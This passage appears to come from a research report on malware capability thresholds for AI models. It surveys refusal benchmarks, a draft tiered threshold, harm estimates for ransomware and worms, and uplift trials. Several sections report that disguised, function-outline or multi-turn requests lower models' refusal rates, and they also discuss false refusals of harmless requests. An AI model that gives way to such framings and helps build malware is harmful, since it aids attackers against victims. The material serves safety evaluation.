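Meta's early tests were mainly of this kind. Bhatt and colleagues wrote 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, 100 for each of ten categories from MITRE ATT&CK, and put them to seven models in 2023. On average the models complied with 53% of the requests, and those specialized in coding complied more often. A second model judged whether each answer would help an attacker, but the test did not require evidence that the code worked. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024), in *CyberSecEval 2*, added requests to attack the tool in which a model runs its code, and found compliance rates between 13% and 47%. They also introduced a false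 refusal rate, the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that a model turns down. Without this rate, a model that refuses everything would look ideal. These results concern models from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

The malware scores in *RedCode* reflect both willingness and ability, because a refusal scored zero. The test gave models 20 tasks in each of eight categories, including ransomware and viruses. Each task was a function outline with a description of what the function should do. This format seldom triggered refusals, even in models that refused similar requests in plain language. But Claude Opus refused 98.9% of the tasks and scored 1.3%, although it was a strong programmer for its time. A developer who took that score as a measure of ability would have concluded that it could not write malware. GPT-3.5 scored zero on its own but 32.5%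 in a set-up that let it revise its work. Revision explains part of the rise, but the model's refusal rate also fell from 87.5% to 30.6%.

Leaving refused tasks out of the calculation helps a little. GPT-4o scored 69.4% while refusing 19.4% of the tasks, so it scored about 86% on those it attempted. That figure may be too high, since a model may refuse the most harmful tasks, and these may also be the hardest. Testing a version of the model that has not yet learned to refuse is better. According to the Forum, developers often test a model before adding safety measures, to find its maximum ability.

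Refusal rates vary more with newer tests but are no easier to compare. Young and Moody reviewed thirteen public collections of malicious coding requests, released between 2023 and 2025, that range from 100 to 12,662 requests. Some requests are openly malicious and others are disguised. In MalwareBench, a 2025 collection, 29 models refused an average of 61% of plainly worded requests, but only 40% once the requests were disguised. In another collection, splitting a harmful task over several messages lowered one model's refusal rate by 54 percentage points. A claim that a model refuses 90% of malware requests therefore means little unless the requests are specified.

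The thirteen collections also have no common categories of malware, and none reports how much independent raters agreed on what counts as a refusal. By Young and Moody's approximate count, trojans and ransomware are well covered, but only two collections include attacks through a software supplier, which is how NotPetya reached its first victims.

Two tests from 2025 come closer to measuring ability. MalwareBench grades the code it receives on four levels, from irrelevant to fully working, although its automated grader agreed with human experts only about 80% of the time. *MalGEN* goes further by running the code. It had eight coding models write a Windows program and a Linux program for each of 120 descriptions of multi-stage attacks, then ran the resulting 1,920 programs in isolated environments. This design suits a threshold better than a refusal test does, because it can show which stages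 of an attack a model can handle. However, each model made only one attempt per description and operating system, so the results don't show how often it would succeed in 20 attempts.

Larger efforts have gone into other skills, such as exploiting flaws or breaking into simulated networks. The Forum lists nine benchmarks that its members have cited for cyber risk, and none is devoted to writing malware.

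### Malware and ordinary programming

One of those nine, SWE-bench Verified, tests whether a model can repair real faults in open-source software, not whether it can carry out attacks. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all cited it, and only one other benchmark on the list has been cited by as many of the Forum's members.

The choice makes sense because malware is mostly ordinary software. A backup program also copies and encrypts files, and a technician's remote-support tool also controls someone else's machine. A model that gets better at writing such programs should also get better at writing malicious ones. Guo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.448 between models' malware scores and their scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Squaring that figure suggests general coding skill accounts for about a fifth of the variation in malware scores. The true link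 is probably stronger, since models that code well but refused to write malware, such as Claude Opus, weakened the correlation. But the correlation rests on nine models, all now old. Bhatt and colleagues likewise reported in 2024 that models with more general coding ability did better at exploiting software flaws.

This overlap limits what a developer can do about malware, because removing the skill would remove much of what customers pay for. A high malware score may also only repeat the result of a general coding test. To distinguish malware skill from general coding skill, a tester could pair each malicious task with a harmless one that makes the same technical demands. For example, writing a program that steals files could be paired with writing one that backs them up. If a model does equally well on both, the malware task has measured general programming skill.

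Evasion and unauthorized spread are harder to match with functions of legitimate software. Administrators use tools that install software on thousands of machines, but they have permission to do so, and few legitimate programs need to hide from security products. A dedicated malware test would add the most to what a developer already knows by measuring these two properties.

A general coding test can still serve as a cheap early filter if it measures coding ability well. Ten days after the Forum published its list in February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

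### A separate threshold or one bottleneck among several

The Forum wants developers to judge malware alongside four other abilities that could remove bottlenecks for attackers. Its full list is:

- planning an attack, for example by gathering information about the target
- discovering a new zero-day exploit
- developing complex malware
- gaining higher privileges, for example by moving through a system
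- attacking a hardened target without human help

For each task, developers should check whether a model performs it, or helps with it, significantly better than other available resources.

The banned accounts give some support to treating malware as one bottleneck among several. If malware were the main obstacle, the accounts that used Claude to develop it should have stood out as the most dangerous, but they did not. Between the first and second halves of the year, the use of Claude to develop malware and other attack tools fell by 12%, while its use to find accounts inside breached networks rose by 8.9%. A developer that watched only malware would have missed the growth in the riskier activity. Still, it is unclear why malware requests are popular. Attackers may be unable to write malware themselves, or they may ask for it because it is what models do best.

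The Forum gives no rule for combining the five abilities, so a developer that finds a model excellent at malware and mediocre at the rest can decide that the overall picture is reassuring. A separate malware threshold would remove that freedom and could also give an earlier warning. Guru and colleagues describe an attacker who has used a model to develop working malware but has no known victim yet. They designed their risk score as a sum partly to account for such cases, since multiplying its parts would reduce the score to zero whenever one was missing.

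Self-spreading malware is the best reason for a separate threshold. In an ordinary attack, better malware removes only one of several obstacles, but a worm also removes the need for an operator to move it through the network. Counting the ability to write a worm as just one of five indicators would understate its importance.

Ordinary malware can therefore remain one of the Forum's bottlenecks. The ability to write malware that evades current defences or spreads by itself should be enough on its own to require safeguards. This threshold would also not affect most defenders, although companies that test security products need realistic samples and would have to apply for access.

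### A draft threshold with three tiers

The threshold below and its figures are illustrative, and no developer uses it. In each test, a programmer without security training works for five days with a version of the model that does not refuse. The programmer may produce up to 20 programs. Testers run them on isolated networks and count only the best one. For tiers 2 and 3, the result counts only if similar programmers cannot match it in the same time with public tools and the best AI models of 2023.

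| Tier | What the best program does | Test network | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: alert level | Completes an attack with several stages | Ordinary machines without security software | Test for tiers 2 and 3 before release |
| 2: evasive malware | Works on at least 80% of unfamiliar machines, and no listed security product flags it for seven days | Current security products, with every patch installed within 30 days of its release | Give help with malware only to verified security professionals |
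| 3: self-spreading malware | Spreads without help, and each infected machine infects more than one other on average | Same as tier 2 | Hold back release and protect the weights until outside experts have failed to defeat the safeguards |

Today's leading models would probably reach tier 1, which only obliges their developers to do more testing. The tiers leave out complexity, novelty and lines of code because these are poor indicators of harm. Models get 20 attempts because an attacker can discard failures. Tier 3 does not require evasion because a fast worm can do its damage before security products catch up.

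Guru and colleagues describe a hard case in which an inexperienced user, experimenting with a coding agent, accidentally produces a working exploit that could spread from machine to machine. The user means no harm and attacks nobody.

The tiers measure what a model can help produce, so the user's innocence doesn't affect the result, but the test network affects it greatly. Suppose the exploit uses a flaw that was patched 60 days ago. Every machine in the test network has the patch, so the exploit infects none of them and the model stays below tier 3. On real networks it could still spread widely, as WannaCry and NotPetya did even though a patch existed. To avoid missing such worms, the test network should have the same share of unpatched machines as a typical organization's network, perhaps one in ten.

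The accident also shows that 20 attempts are too few to catch rare events. Something that happens once in 100,000 sessions will almost certainly not appear in 20 attempts, but it would happen about 100 times if ten million users had one session each. More attempts would help, though no developer can run enough to rule out every rare event. The developer can instead repeat the tier 3 test as soon as one case is confirmed, starting from the requests that led to the exploit. If the resulting program spreads through the corrected network, the model has crossed tier 3, whatever it scored before release.

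## Deriving the threshold from an estimate of harm

Any figure in a threshold, such as the share of machines on which a model's malware must work, is arbitrary until somebody connects it to harm. A developer can do this by deciding how much harm is intolerable, working out how attackers could cause that much, and then finding the level of capability at which a model would make this too likely. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends this order, but would still have developers base release decisions mainly on the capability threshold.

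### How much harm is too much

Published harm levels differ a hundredfold. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) points out that xAI's definition of a catastrophe and California's Senate Bill 53 both use a figure of $1 billion, while OpenAI tracks abilities that could cause more than $100 billion in harm. The European Union's code of practice covers cyber offence as one of four systemic risks but leaves each signatory to define its own tiers.

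The choice of figure matters for malware. Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya cost about $10 billion, ten times California's figure and a tenth of OpenAI's. They put WannaCry at about $1 billion, well below the $4 billion that others give. Both worms could have done more damage. An accidental kill switch stopped WannaCry after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think that worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion, so help with a worm of this type may reach even OpenAI's level.

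A limit on risk needs a likelihood as well as a level of harm. Under American aviation rules, for example, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). None of the AI harm levels above has a frequency attached. A developer also needs to choose the period over which to count expected costs. Halstead and Righetti suggest roughly the next 6 to 12 months, and they leave it to others to decide how much risk is acceptable.

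### The basic calculation

For attacks that happen often, the calculation has four parts:

> expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose that 100 criminal groups each attempt 10 ransomware attacks a year, that 5% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs $2 million. The expected harm is 100 × 10 × 0.05 × $2 million, or $100 million a year. Suppose also that a developer decides its model must not push this total above $200 million. If the model affected only the success rate, the total would reach the limit when that rate doubled to 10%.

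But a useful model may also attract new groups and save existing ones time. If 120 groups make 12 attempts each, total harm passes $200 million once more than 100 of the 1,440 attempts succeed, a success rate of about 6.9%. The capability threshold is then the level of ability that would raise attackers' success rate from 5% to 6.9%.

The developer can measure success rates in a trial, but no test of the model shows how many people will take up crime because of it. In this example, allowing for criminals' behaviour, even with modest guesses, reduces the permitted improvement from five percentage points to less than two, so a developer that looked only at its trial results would set the threshold far too high.

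### A model of AI-assisted worms

Major worms are too rare to count attempts and success rates by the year, so they need a different calculation. Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), modelled worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data on large numbers of machines. They estimated how much the expected damage would grow if AI helped more people build such worms.

A worm needs an exploit and a payload, the part that does the damage. Halstead and Righetti concluded that the exploit is the bottleneck because it is much harder to make. They call the kind that matters an elite exploit. It infects a machine without any action by the user, lets the attacker run any code remotely, gains at least administrator privileges, and works on more than 10 million systems.

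History gives this conclusion some support. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of machines. Email filters and automatic patching then made this much harder. Of the 17 major worms in the dataset that Halstead and Righetti use, the only two since 2009 are WannaCry and NotPetya. States launched both, and even those states relied on EternalBlue, a leaked exploit that somebody else had built. Two worms are a small sample, but the experts and forecasters whom Halstead and Righetti surveyed also judged elite exploits much harder to build than the other parts of a worm, often by a factor of ten or more.

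A malware threshold should therefore give little weight to the ability to write a worm's payload. The draft threshold's third tier, which tests whether a model's program spreads through a patched network, captures the bottleneck because the program cannot spread without a suitable exploit.

Halstead and Righetti sort attackers into five levels, using a scale from the research organization RAND. The numbers of attackers in the table come from their own small survey and are uncertain.

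| Level | Most demanding operation it can manage | Example | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some training, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million |
| 2 | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 10,000–100,000 |
| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Well-known criminal groups | 100–1,000 |
| 4 | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million | North Korea, Iran | 10–50 |
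| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | United States, China, Russia | About 5 |

For each level, the model multiplies two probabilities. Capability is the chance that attackers at that level could launch a data-damaging worm within the year, and willingness is the chance that at least one of them would do so if able. The product, *p*, is the chance of an attack from that level. To avoid counting a year twice when two levels attack, the model calculates the chance that nobody attacks and subtracts it from one:

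> expected harm = [1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)(1 − p<sub>3</sub>)(1 − p<sub>4</sub>)(1 − p<sub>5</sub>)] × damage per attack

The result covers only the first major worm of the year because Halstead and Righetti saw no good way to model the better defences or imitators that worm might prompt.

They calculated the harm twice, once for a world in which AI improves no further and once for a scenario called Elite Exploit Uplift. In this scenario, anyone can download a frontier AI model that has no safeguards, and a study finds that the model enables 25% of level 2 hackers to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work.

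This example uses invented numbers to derive a threshold. Suppose a worm attack would cause $10 billion in harm and that, without AI, the yearly chance of an attack is zero for levels 1 and 2, 1% for level 3, 3% for level 4 and 2% for level 5. The combined chance is 5.9%, so the expected yearly harm is $590 million. Now suppose a model gives level 2 a capability of 25%. If willingness at that level is 60%, its chance of attacking is 15% (25% × 60%). This raises the combined chance to 20% and the expected yearly harm to $2 billion. A developer whose limit on expected yearly harm was $2 billion would therefore set its threshold at a capability of 25% for level 2.

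That threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If willingness is 30%, the model can reach a capability of 50% before expected harm passes $2 billion. If a worm costs $20 billion, the threshold drops to about 7%, because other attackers already account for more than half of the $2 billion limit.

Halstead and Righetti based their estimates on their own judgement and a survey of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Twenty-one people answered the first round in the summer of 2025, and seventeen answered the second that winter, only four of whom were experts. Respondents estimated capability and willingness, while Halstead and Righetti estimated the damage themselves. Respondents also estimated the total risk directly, as a check on the model's structure.

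In the model, Elite Exploit Uplift would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first worm. In the direct estimates, the median probability of at least one worm costing $10 billion or more in 2026 about tripled. Median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

The direct estimates seem to start from a high baseline. If a fivefold rise leads to at least $10 billion a year, the respondents expected at least $2 billion a year without better AI. WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $11 billion by Halstead and Righetti's own figures, or roughly $1 billion a year averaged over the decade from 2017. The respondents may have been right to allow for worse worms than any so far, but the extra harm in their answers depends partly on their judgement of how lucky the world has been to avoid such worms.

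Respondents and authors broadly agreed on the order of magnitude of the total but disagreed strongly about its parts, especially the willingness of states and the capability of middle-level attackers. The model also has no separate term for the number of attackers at each level, and it assumes that all attackers at a level are equally capable. But Elite Exploit Uplift makes only a quarter of level 2 hackers capable, which is between 2,500 and 25,000 people, any one of whom could release a worm. Halstead and Righetti say in hindsight that a separate term for the number of attackers might have been better.

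The scenario has become less hypothetical since the survey, in which the median expert expected Elite Exploit Uplift in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Models became much better at developing exploits in 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both forecasts conservative. When they wrote, they did not think the bar had been met, because nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards. This reasoning suits an estimate of present danger but not a capability threshold, which disregards safeguards. Halstead and Righetti say only that it is difficult to rule out that a model of Mythos's level without safeguards would reach the bar.

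### Nine attacks, step by step

Ransomware and fraud are common enough for the simpler formula. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), part of a project led by SaferAI, applies it to nine kinds of attack. The paper calculates the chance of success from the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, assuming that an attacker must succeed at every tactic a scenario includes.

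Under this assumption, the chances of success at each step multiply, so one weak step can make the whole attack unlikely to succeed. Suppose that an attack has six steps and that the attacker has a 90% chance at five of them but only a 10% chance of evading detection. The attack succeeds 5.9% of the time. A model that raised the chance of evasion to 50% would raise overall success to 29.5%, while one that made the other five steps certain would raise it to only 10%.

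To connect these chances to a model's ability, Murray and colleagues asked what attackers could achieve with an AI that can solve a particular test task. They considered 24 benchmarks and used two. Cybench contains 40 hacking puzzles, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench contains real flaws from programmes that pay researchers to report them. They excluded most of the other benchmarks because they use multiple-choice questions or have another model grade the answers. The excluded benchmarks include *RedCode*, which has malware tasks, so the estimates aren't based on any test of malware writing, even for steps that depend on malware.

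Murray and colleagues made a further approximation to turn a benchmark score into a level of ability. The best agent on BountyBench had solved five of 47 tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty, counting from the easiest. They added these ranks and found the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks add up to no more than the same total, 113. That run contains 14 tasks, so they treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The agent had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder tasks.

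Nine of the 43 security experts invited estimated the effect of AI on one scenario, ransomware against a small or medium-sized company. They used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their answers. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, giving a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence for each. They disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, and more so as the benchmark tasks became harder. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

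Murray and colleagues needed thousands of estimates to cover nine scenarios, so they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds. On the one scenario that people had also assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and because the formula multiplies its parts, the two results for the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the people did, but this may only be because one model produced all their estimates.

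The last step was a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picked an expert at random, drew a value for each part of the formula from the range that expert considered plausible, and calculated the harm. The results show how likely different totals are. This is better than multiplying the best guesses, which would hide how uncertain the answer is.

The table gives the direction of the results for the best AI of 2025, compared with a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help. Attacker levels are the same as in the worm model.

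| Attack | Attacker level | Change in expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud through phishing emails | 1 | Largest rise |
| Data theft and extortion with purchased passwords | 2 | Rise |
| Phishing to steal login details and sell them | 2 | Rise |
| Flooding a bank's or company's website with traffic | 3 | Rise |
| Ransomware against a small or medium-sized company | 3 | Rise |
| Ransomware against a large company | 3 | Fall |
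| Sabotage of a regional electricity supplier | 4 | Rise |
| Sabotage of a major electricity supplier | 4 | Rise |
| Espionage with malware that rewrites itself | 5 | Fall |

Risk rose further when Murray and colleagues assumed an AI that could solve every benchmark task. No single factor in the formula explained the increases, although the number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor. Among the tactics, AI helped most with getting into a network, running malicious code there and causing the final damage. Models were already good at writing personalized emails, which explains the phishing result.

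The two falls are harder to believe, and one of them concerns the scenario that depends most on malware. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, but a state's hackers could stop using a tool that made them worse. Murray and colleagues give a second cause. The simulated experts often replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrow, symmetric one, which lowers the average even if the AI has no effect. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

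### Updating an estimate with test results

Murray and colleagues store each scenario as a Bayesian network, the kind of diagram that Jackson and colleagues proposed as a basis for thresholds. Each point stands for something uncertain, such as whether a model can write evasive malware. An arrow between two points means that the answer to the first changes the probabilities for the second. New evidence about any point updates the probabilities for everything that depends on it.

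In the ransomware example, with 120 groups making 12 attempts each, suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model can write evasive malware. If it can, attackers will succeed 9% of the time and cause $259 million of harm a year. If it can't, they will succeed 5% of the time and cause $144 million. The expected harm is 0.3 × $259 million + 0.7 × $144 million, or about $179 million, which is under the $200 million limit.

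The developer then runs a test that a capable model passes 80% of the time and an incapable one 10% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is capable rises to (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 77%. The expected harm rises to $233 million, which puts the model over the limit. If it fails, the chance drops to 9% and the expected harm to $154 million. Even before the test, there was a 30% chance that the true figure was $259 million. A developer that looks only at the average would miss this, so a limit should also come with a required level of confidence that the harm is below it.

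Jackson and colleagues favour these networks because they can combine different kinds of evidence, including benchmark scores, expert opinion and incident reports. Their case study on phishing separates several effects of AI, including more realistic messages, better targeting, automated infrastructure and a larger volume of attacks, and also considers AI-enabled countermeasures. Measuring these separately can show which of them is driving the risk. They use the case to demonstrate the method and do not derive a definitive threshold from it.

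A malware network could use properties that testers can already measure, such as reliability, evasion and spread, but it is difficult to supply the probabilities that every arrow requires. Murray and colleagues kept their networks manageable by making each step of an attack depend only on the previous step and a benchmark score. As a result, their networks can be used to estimate the chance that a whole attack succeeds, but not to answer other questions, such as how much more likely an attacker who evades detection is to steal the data.

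### Measuring the attacker's costs

Google DeepMind's researchers took a route that stops short of estimating harm. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez and colleagues measured how much cheaper AI makes an attack. They drew on more than 12,000 real cases in which people tried to use AI in cyberattacks, and sorted attacks into seven types:

- phishing
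- malware
- denial of service, or flooding a system with traffic
- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept messages between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips commands into a website's database
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which makes a web page run an attacker's code in visitors' browsers

Rodriguez and colleagues divided representative attacks into the stages of Lockheed Martin's kill chain and asked experts how many resources each stage takes. They counted a stage as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources. Their 50 test challenges, which include malware development, help measure how much a model reduces the resources needed for these stages.

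For example, if an attack costs $100,000 and writing the malware accounts for $25,000 of that, malware is a bottleneck. A model that cuts the malware cost to $5,000 makes the whole attack 20% cheaper.

Costs are easier to check than yearly harm, because investigators can look up prices and ask experts how long a job takes. They also fit thresholds such as Magic's tenfold cut. But cheaper attacks cause more harm only if cost was holding attackers back, and some criminals may be more afraid of arrest. To set a threshold from a limit on harm, a developer would still have to estimate how many more attacks a 20% saving would bring. Murray and colleagues, in their methodology paper, prefer to identify bottlenecks by each step's probability of success, which they think applies more easily to dangers outside computing. They also found the seven types too coarse for their cyber models, since phishing,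 for example, is only one step of an attack.

### How reliable the estimates are

All of these methods depend on information that criminals and their victims have good reasons to hide. Calculating a success rate requires data on both failed and successful attacks, but attackers rarely publish anything about their failures, and companies may conceal successful attacks to protect their reputations. Published figures for the same quantity often differ widely, and ransom payments can change sharply from year to year. The wide ranges in the SaferAI models allow for this, but the ranges are also experts' guesses, and the panel's members differed greatly in how well they judged their own uncertainty.

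The link between a benchmark and a real attack is weaker still. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connect a score on either benchmark with attackers' success. Their panel agreed that an AI able to solve only the easier tasks would hardly help anyone break into a company's network. Some experts thought one of the harder tasks would matter less than an easier one, because the easier one resembled flaws that attackers use on websites. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which phishing depends on. Some obstacles are not technical. One argument from the experts was that joining a ransomware operation is harder than carrying out the attack, since the LockBit group had demanded a one-bitcoin deposit from new partners.

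Rare disasters cause a different problem, because they can make up most of the average harm, while experts estimate that average by thinking about ordinary years. Suppose that a kind of malware costs $100 million in 99 years out of 100 and $100 billion in the other. The average is about $1.1 billion a year, and the disaster accounts for 91% of it. An expert who expects the disaster once in 200 years would estimate an average of about $600 million. Nobody has enough experience to say which frequency is right. Murray and colleagues concede that their method handles such extremes poorly and suggest modelling them separately. They also suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed a given amount. Halstead and Righetti worded their question this way when they asked about worms costing $10 billion or more.

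The modellers mainly reply that developers who avoid numbers still have to make the same judgements, but in a form that is harder to check. With a model, critics can accept the damage figure and reject the one for willingness. Halstead and Righetti add that an estimate can guide a decision even if only its order of magnitude is right. Murray and colleagues point out that the nuclear power and aviation industries took decades to develop their methods. They also defend using benchmarks, arguing that experiments with real attackers are expensive, cannot be run with the most capable states, and cannot cover models that do not exist yet.

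These replies justify making the estimates, but not using them to set a precise threshold. In the ransomware example, the difference between safety and danger was a rise in the success rate from 5% to 6.9%, while human and simulated experts could differ by more than a factor of ten on the same scenario. An estimate this rough can support a decision only when the expected harm is far above or far below the limit. It is more useful for choosing what to test. Halstead and Righetti's conclusion that exploits are the bottleneck for worms holds whether the extra harm is $1 billion or $10 billion a year, and it gives a developer good reason to measure how much its model helps people build exploits.

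## Measuring how much a model helps human attackers

An uplift trial measures a model's effect instead of relying on an expert's guess. Researchers recruit people of a set skill level, randomly assign them to work with or without the model, give both groups the same tasks and compare the results. Cyber trials usually use capture-the-flag challenges, in which participants break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and retrieve hidden text that proves they got in.

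Random assignment is important because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that at NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking competition, 73% of 120 teams using AI finished at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. But the teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, and a team that can set up AI agents may already be better at hacking. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) is even weaker evidence because it compares one beginner using an AI hacking tool with 29 people who had entered the same competition a year earlier.

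### Meta's trial of Llama 3

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), the third version of Meta's security tests, includes an early cyber uplift study. The researchers recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in attacking computers and half with technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each person spent an hour attacking a practice machine with a search engine, then an hour attacking a different machine with a search engine and Llama 3 405B, then Meta's largest model, without safeguards. The researchers divided each attack into four phases: scanning the machine, identifying a weakness, getting in and taking full control.

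The novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, out of a possible 124 each time. Where they reached the same phase in both hours, they were about nine minutes faster with the model. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model. Neither group's change was statistically significant. For the novices the p-value was 0.34, so if the model had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time. No novice took full control of a machine in either hour.

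Everyone used the model in the second hour, so the novices may have improved because they had just practised. The participants may also have been tired or rushing to their next meeting. Wan and colleagues randomized which machine came first, but that doesn't separate the model's effect from the effect of the second hour. Both machines were among the easiest on the training site that supplied them.

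Asking participants whether the model helped would not have solved the problem. Of the 31 novices, 22 said they learned faster or more efficiently with it, but participants' opinions of the model had almost no correlation with how much time it saved them.

### The RAND trial

RAND ran a larger trial for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 157 people attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The participants were novices and people with more technical skill, but none were expert attackers. Only half had access to AI models, which included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

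The challenges covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Malware writing was not one of the areas, so the trial provides little evidence about malware itself, though it covers exploits, which Halstead and Righetti identified as the bottleneck for worms. Three of the tests were attack chains, in which participants had to carry out an attack from start to finish.

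Most of the estimated effects on completing a chain were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI access raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technical participants' rate by 5. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, rather than improving their performance throughout the chain.

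The 18-point figure is very uncertain. Suppose half of the participants were novices, or about 39 in each group, and 30% of the novices without AI completed the chain. The margin of error would then be about 21 points either way, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 39.

Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not statistically significant either. The times also exclude everyone who failed. If AI helped some slow novices finish when they would otherwise have given up, their long times would make AI look less useful than it was.

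The models' safeguards also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI access had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests. Capability thresholds concern what a model can do without safeguards, so the trial may underestimate the relevant uplift. Meta's trial avoided this problem by using an unmoderated model.

A third experiment found a larger effect on a different skill. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original source code. Both malware analysts and attackers looking for flaws need this skill. The researchers measured the understanding rate, or score divided by time, of 24 novices and 24 experts. AI roughly doubled the novices' rate, bringing them to about the experts' level, while the experts gained almost nothing.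 Novices also appeared to gain more than skilled participants in the Meta and RAND trials, which makes the pattern more believable than either of those trials could alone. But the tasks may have left the experts little room to improve.

### What the comparison group may use

The same model can look dangerous or harmless depending on what the comparison group has access to. In an invented example, 40% of people succeed with the new model.

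| Comparison group has | Its success rate | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Basic hacking tools only | 5% | 35 percentage points |
| The same tools and a search engine | 20% | 20 percentage points |
| The same tools, a search engine and last year's AI models | 35% | 5 percentage points |

All three answers are correct, but to different questions. A comparison with attackers who have no AI measures how much AI has helped attackers in total, while a comparison with attackers using last year's models measures what one new release adds. Relying only on the second comparison can hide the gradual increase in risk that Jackson and colleagues warned about.

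Last year's models are nevertheless a realistic alternative for an attacker, because anyone can download open-weight models and keep using them. AISI found in 2026 that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

A trial can include several comparisons. In *REx86* (2025), 63 cybersecurity students analysed a malware specimen made for the experiment. Some worked without AI, some with a general coding model and some with a version of that model tuned for reverse engineering. Comparing the two AI groups isolates the effect of the tuning, while comparing either with the unaided group measures the total help from that model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices using AI with unaided novices, human experts and the models alone. The comparison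 with experts is especially useful if a threshold depends on whether a beginner can do specialist work.

Keeping AI away from the comparison group is also difficult. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift trials. One pointed out that patients in a drug trial probably can't get the drug unless the researchers give it to them, but people in an AI trial can open a chatbot. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 20% to 40%, and a quarter of the comparison group secretly uses it. That group's success rate rises to 25%, and the measured uplift falls from 20 points to 15. It can help to restrict laptops, block websites, and let participants admit afterwards, without penalty, that they used AI.

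### How many people a trial needs

A trial that finds no significant effect may simply have been too small. Researchers usually call a result significant at the 5% level, which means that a model with no effect would produce a false alarm one time in 20. They also choose the trial's power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. For a power of 80%, the approximate number of people in each group is:

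> n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>))]² / (p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)²

Here p<sub>1</sub> is the success rate without the model, p<sub>2</sub> is the rate with it, and p̄ is the average of the two. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If the model raises success from 20% to 40%, p̄ is 30% and the calculation is (1.96 × √0.42 + 0.84 × √0.40)² / 0.04, or about 81 people per group.

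| Success without the model | Success with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 81 |
| 20% | 30% | 293 |
| 10% | 30% | 62 |
| 5% | 10% | 434 |

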